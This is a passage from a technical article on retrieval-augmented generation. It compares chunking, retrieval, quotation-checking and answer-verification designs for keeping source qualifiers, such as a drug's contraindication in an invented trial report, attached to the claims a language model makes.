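One sentence in an article about Berlin begins "Its more than 3.85 million inhabitants" and never names the city. Late chunking raised the sentence's similarity to the query "Berlin" from 0.71 to 0.82. Across four test collections and three embedding models, the average search score (nDCG at 10) rose by 1.5 to 1.9 points from about 52. Late chunking requires one pass of a long-context embedding model per document, as *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) points out. *Context is Gold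 to find the Gold Passage* (2025) trains embedding models specifically for late chunking.

Late chunking could help a search for Inhaler X find the liver warning, but it changes only the embedding. The language model still receives a chunk that begins with "It" and doesn't name the drug, so it may attribute the warning to the wrong one.

Merola and Singh (2025), in *Reconstructing Context*, compared both methods with ordinary chunking. They concluded that contextual retrieval preserves coherence better but needs more computing power, while late chunking is more efficient but tends to lose relevance and completeness. Writing notes for long documents took about 20 GB of graphics memory, so they tested contextual retrieval on only 50 queries and about 300 documents. Neither method made a notable difference to the final answers, but that test used a collection of short passages without the documents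 they came from, which left little context to restore.

*QChunker* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the chunk itself. One model lists what the chunk lacks, such as definitions or background assumptions, and another adds the missing information, using only what the document explicitly states. This could turn "participants" into "adults with mild asthma". But the second model must also leave out anything that would introduce an irrelevant new topic. A caveat often changes the topic, so this rule could keep the liver warning out of the chunk about night-time attacks.

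### Storing claims with their qualifiers

In an ordinary RAG system, the model reads the same text that the software searches. *M-RAG* (2026) argues for using separate texts. Its software extracts records from complete documents. Each record has a key for searching and a fuller passage that gives the model the detail, so the key can be short.

A claim record could use this split to keep a claim and its qualifiers together. TriQua, the scoring tool by Liu and colleagues, is a partial model because it stores a core claim with separate qualifiers. The record would also need a field for certainty and a different rule about what belongs to a claim. TriQua attaches a qualifier only if it directly modifies the claim, and stores other facts separately. The liver warning is about the inhaler, not about whether attacks become less frequent, so TriQua would probably give it its own entry. To be useful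 to a doctor, the record has to link the warning to every claim about the inhaler's benefits.

Here is the invented trial report as a record of this kind:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Search key | Inhaler X, asthma, night-time attacks, effectiveness, safety |
| Claim | "It may reduce night-time attacks." (It = Inhaler X) |
| Certainty | "may" |
| Population | "240 adults with mild asthma" |
| Duration | "12 weeks" |
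| Exception | "No benefit was seen in smokers." |
| Contraindication | "It should not be given to people with liver disease." |
| Not established | "The trial was too short to assess long-term safety." |
| Source | Document name and sentence numbers |

Storing the claim alone would separate it further from its qualifiers than ordinary chunking does. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) similarly criticizes systems that index single factual statements for losing the context between them. When Abaskohi and colleagues tested nine methods on legal documents, a system of this type found 24.8% of the relevant evidence, the lowest share.

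A language model would have to fill in the records, and its mistakes would affect every later answer. In *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills*, Bako, Min and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how often such mistakes occur. They had GPT-4.1 write about 2,700 summary pages as a guide to Airbnb's customer-support articles. A stronger model checked all 3,168 links from these pages to the articles and found that about 4% were broken, irrelevant or poorly supported. The system searches the summary pages but quotes only from the articles, so a faulty page can hide evidence but can't change its wording. Claim records can have the same protection if every field except the search key is an exact quotation.

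### Returning the text around a match

Small chunks match a question precisely but often omit the next sentence, which may contain a qualifier. Parent-document retrieval searches small chunks and then gives the model the larger section they came from. The larger section takes up more of the model's context, so a designer has to decide when to include it.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *HiChunk*, set out explicit rules. Their software replaces chunks with the whole section if the search has found at least two of the section's chunks, if the section fits in the remaining token budget, and if the chunks found add up to at least

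threshold = (section length / 3) × (1 + tokens used / token budget)

For example, if a 900-token section is divided into 200-token chunks and the budget is 4,000 tokens, the threshold early in the process is just over 300 tokens, so two chunks are enough. When the system has used half its budget, the threshold is 450 tokens, so three chunks are needed.

These rules would recover a caveat that comes two sentences after a well-matched passage. They don't help when a claim's chunk is the only one retrieved from its section. A limitation in the discussion would also be missed unless the software merged sections all the way up to the whole paper.

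SproutRAG, by Abaskohi and colleagues, groups sentences into larger units based on their content. A model with 1.3 billion parameters calculates how strongly the sentences in a document relate to each other. SproutRAG then joins the two most closely related pieces, represents the new piece by the average of their embeddings, and repeats this until the document forms a single tree. A search can return a piece from any level of the tree. In the software contract described earlier, it returned a four-sentence unit containing both the liability cap and its exceptions. The joined pieces don't have to be adjacent, so in principle a claim could be grouped with a distant limitation.

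On the legal documents, SproutRAG found an average of 36.9% of the relevant evidence across its top one, three and five results, and 31.9% when it could return only the smallest pieces. The larger units evidently help, but SproutRAG still missed nearly two-thirds of the evidence. It used 4,382 tokens and 0.19 seconds per question, after one-time training on 30,000 examples. PageIndex, in which a language model reasons through a document's structure, gave better answers but used 24,620 tokens and 2.8 seconds per question.

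### Searching for limits

Retrieving a larger section doesn't help if the search misses the right part of the document. CA-RAG, a system by Kumar and colleagues for drafting data-sharing agreements, expands the query with a list of what each section of an agreement must contain. It takes these requirements from a formal list of document parts and from a network of policy rules that label actions as required, permitted or prohibited.

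An automatic audit checked the finished agreements against a list of clauses:

| Where the requirements were used | Clauses covered |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (ordinary RAG) | 75.9% |
| In the search and the writing prompt (CA-RAG) | 77.8% |
| Only in the writing prompt | 78.7% |

The requirements seem to have helped slightly, but changing the search added nothing on this measure. The differences are also small, about the size of the audit's average error of 2.6 points against manual checks. A model can also raise its clause coverage by writing a required clause without any evidence for it. Kumar and colleagues found that CA-RAG retrieved better evidence than ordinary search in healthcare, but less direct support for the mandatory clauses in finance.

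A hospital could adapt the idea with a short list of things to search for with every question about a treatment: contraindications, groups that did not benefit, trial length and contrary findings. Adding all four to one query might make its embedding less specific, so separate searches are probably better. After finding the main evidence, the system would search the same paper for limits and the rest of the collection for studies with contrary findings. To find those studies, it could filter for phrases such as "no evidence of", which helped Sahoo and colleagues find contradictions.

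Some indirect evidence supports searching again. Airbnb's system runs three to five queries per case and can run more when it notices that evidence is missing. Its quotations were enough to reconstruct the approved advice in 83.3% of cases, compared with 59.8% for a setup that used the company's existing search service and a script that could not search again once it had started writing. Bako and colleagues warn that the two setups differed in other ways, so repeated searching may explain only part of the gap. Searching took about one of the 90 seconds that each case required, so additional searches can add little time. However, an agent follows up only on gaps it notices, while a fixed list of searches runs regardless. A doctor's question about effectiveness, for example, gives an agent little reason to notice that a liver warning is missing.

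### Quotations that software can check

Once the evidence is in the prompt, the simplest way to stop a model from rewording a hedge is to make it quote. Airbnb's system writes advice for support staff and attaches quotations from the company's articles. Before saving a quotation, a program checks that it matches text in the cited article, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation style, and rejects the output if it doesn't.

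Bako and colleagues tested this on 132 real cases. Of the 1,769 quotations, 99.7% matched the article exactly, and the rest differed only in whether an apostrophe was curly or straight. The program rejects quotations with any other difference, so none could appear in the results. The researchers did not record how many attempts it rejected, so the figure doesn't show how accurately the model quotes without this check.

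An exact quotation can still omit a caveat. "It may reduce night-time attacks" would pass the check without the liver warning, and the sentence capping the provider's liability in the software contract would pass without the sentence that lifts the cap. A quotation can even reverse the source's meaning. The trial report contains the words "be given to people with liver disease", but they come just after "should not". Requiring whole sentences would prevent that reversal. Preventing omissions also requires a rule that a quoted claim must appear with its linked caveats, which a claim record makes possible.

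A language model judged the quotations in the Airbnb test insufficient in 22 of the 132 cases. Bako and colleagues examined these failures and found that the missing step was typically something experienced staff knew but no article contained, so the figure does not measure how often caveats were omitted.

The check also doesn't prevent the advice from overstating the articles, although a reader can compare it with the quotations beside it. The system takes about 90 seconds per case, compared with 8 to 9 seconds for the company's existing assistant, so it suits work that can wait. Bako and colleagues recommend it only where a person reviews every case.

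### Rejecting claims that go beyond the source

If a system writes its answers in its own words, a second program can check them before anyone reads them. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, label each answer as supported, refuted or insufficiently supported by the retrieved passages. A small model first compares the answer with every passage and estimates the probability of support, contradiction or neither. A second step combines the estimates. Taking only the highest support score would let one favourable passage hide a missing piece of evidence, while averaging would dilute a clear contradiction among irrelevant passages. SURE-RAG therefore also measures how much the passages disagree and how uncertain the estimates are. It answers only if the label is "supported" and

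P(supported) − βu ≥ τ

where u is the combined uncertainty, β sets how much it counts and τ is the minimum score.

On a benchmark of questions that require several facts, the system's labels had an average F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4o as a judge. When the system answered only the 30% of questions with the highest scores, the share of unsupported answers fell from 25.9% to 16.4%. On a separate collection of AI answers, its F1 for detecting errors was only 0.33, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4o.

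Neither result shows whether it would catch "reduces" in place of "may reduce". Qiu and colleagues made the contradicted answers in their benchmark by changing names, numbers and dates or by swapping yes and no, not by removing hedges. Their rule of treating an unresolved conflict as insufficient evidence and withholding the answer is also too strict for some purposes. A doctor would often find an answer that reports both findings more useful.

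A checker for qualifiers would compare each claim with its record and reject the claim if its wording is more certain than the source, its population is wider or a required exception is missing. The paired judge that Belem and colleagues developed could check certainty. Its early version detected 91% of increases in certainty, with 9% false alarms. At those rates, if 40 of 100 draft claims were too strong and the other 60 were accurate, a checker would pass about 4 of the 40 and 55 of the 60, reducing the share of overstated claims from 40% to about 6%. More would get through if the increases in certainty were subtle. Each check takes two model calls, and every rejected claim needs a rewrite.

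### Giving the model the whole document

The most direct way to avoid losing qualifiers through splitting is to keep documents whole. In 2024, Anthropic advised developers to put an entire collection into the prompt if it was smaller than 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages. Storing the processed text between questions, known as prompt caching, could cut the cost by up to 90%. For a larger collection, a system can search for the relevant documents and give the model each one in full.

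The model would then receive the liver warning even if nobody searched for it. It could still miss the warning, because models tend to overlook information in the middle of long inputs, as Shah and colleagues note. In the credit card study by Hiray and colleagues, giving the model whole agreements improved accuracy only modestly and required roughly two to three times as much text as the retrieved chunks. The model still missed conditions.

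A model can also state a claim more strongly than the source does, even when it has the complete document. A hospital that uses whole papers would therefore still need a checker for the answers, but it wouldn't need overlapping chunks, notes or clause-level search.

### Which designs have been tested on qualifiers

| What the tests measured | Designs |
|---|---|
| Whether required limits or instructions survived | CA-RAG; a separate list of user constraints |
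| Whether the evidence or answer was complete | Airbnb's checked quotations; HiChunk |
| Whether the search found relevant text | Contextual retrieval; late chunking; SproutRAG |
| Whether answers or labels were correct | SproutRAG; SURE-RAG; whole credit card agreements |

The separate list that Wang and colleagues built for agents with long histories has the strongest result, but it preserved users' instructions. CA-RAG's mandatory clauses are contract terms. None of these tests measured how many of a source's hedges, patient groups or study limitations reached the answer.

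HiChunk's benchmark comes closer than most question sets to testing whether a system keeps the surrounding text, because its answers draw on about 20 sentences of evidence each. In two of the older sets that Lu and colleagues examined, the average was 1.7. A system can do well on a question with one or two sentences of evidence even if it loses everything around them.

### From the record to an answer

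The designs can work together. When the doctor asks, "Does Inhaler X work for asthma?", the question matches the record's search key. The system retrieves the complete record, including the liver warning, which might not have matched the question by itself. It also searches for other trials and finds none.

Suppose the model's first draft is "Inhaler X reduces night-time attacks in adults with mild asthma." The checker compares it with the record and finds that "reduces" is more certain than "may reduce". The duration, the exception for smokers, the contraindication and the gap in safety evidence are all missing. The system returns the draft to the model with the quotations for those fields, and the model writes:

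> Inhaler X may reduce night-time attacks in adults with mild asthma, but it should not be given to people with liver disease, and the 12-week trial showed no benefit in smokers and was too short to assess long-term safety.

This version passes. It leaves out the number of participants, which the hospital has marked as optional.
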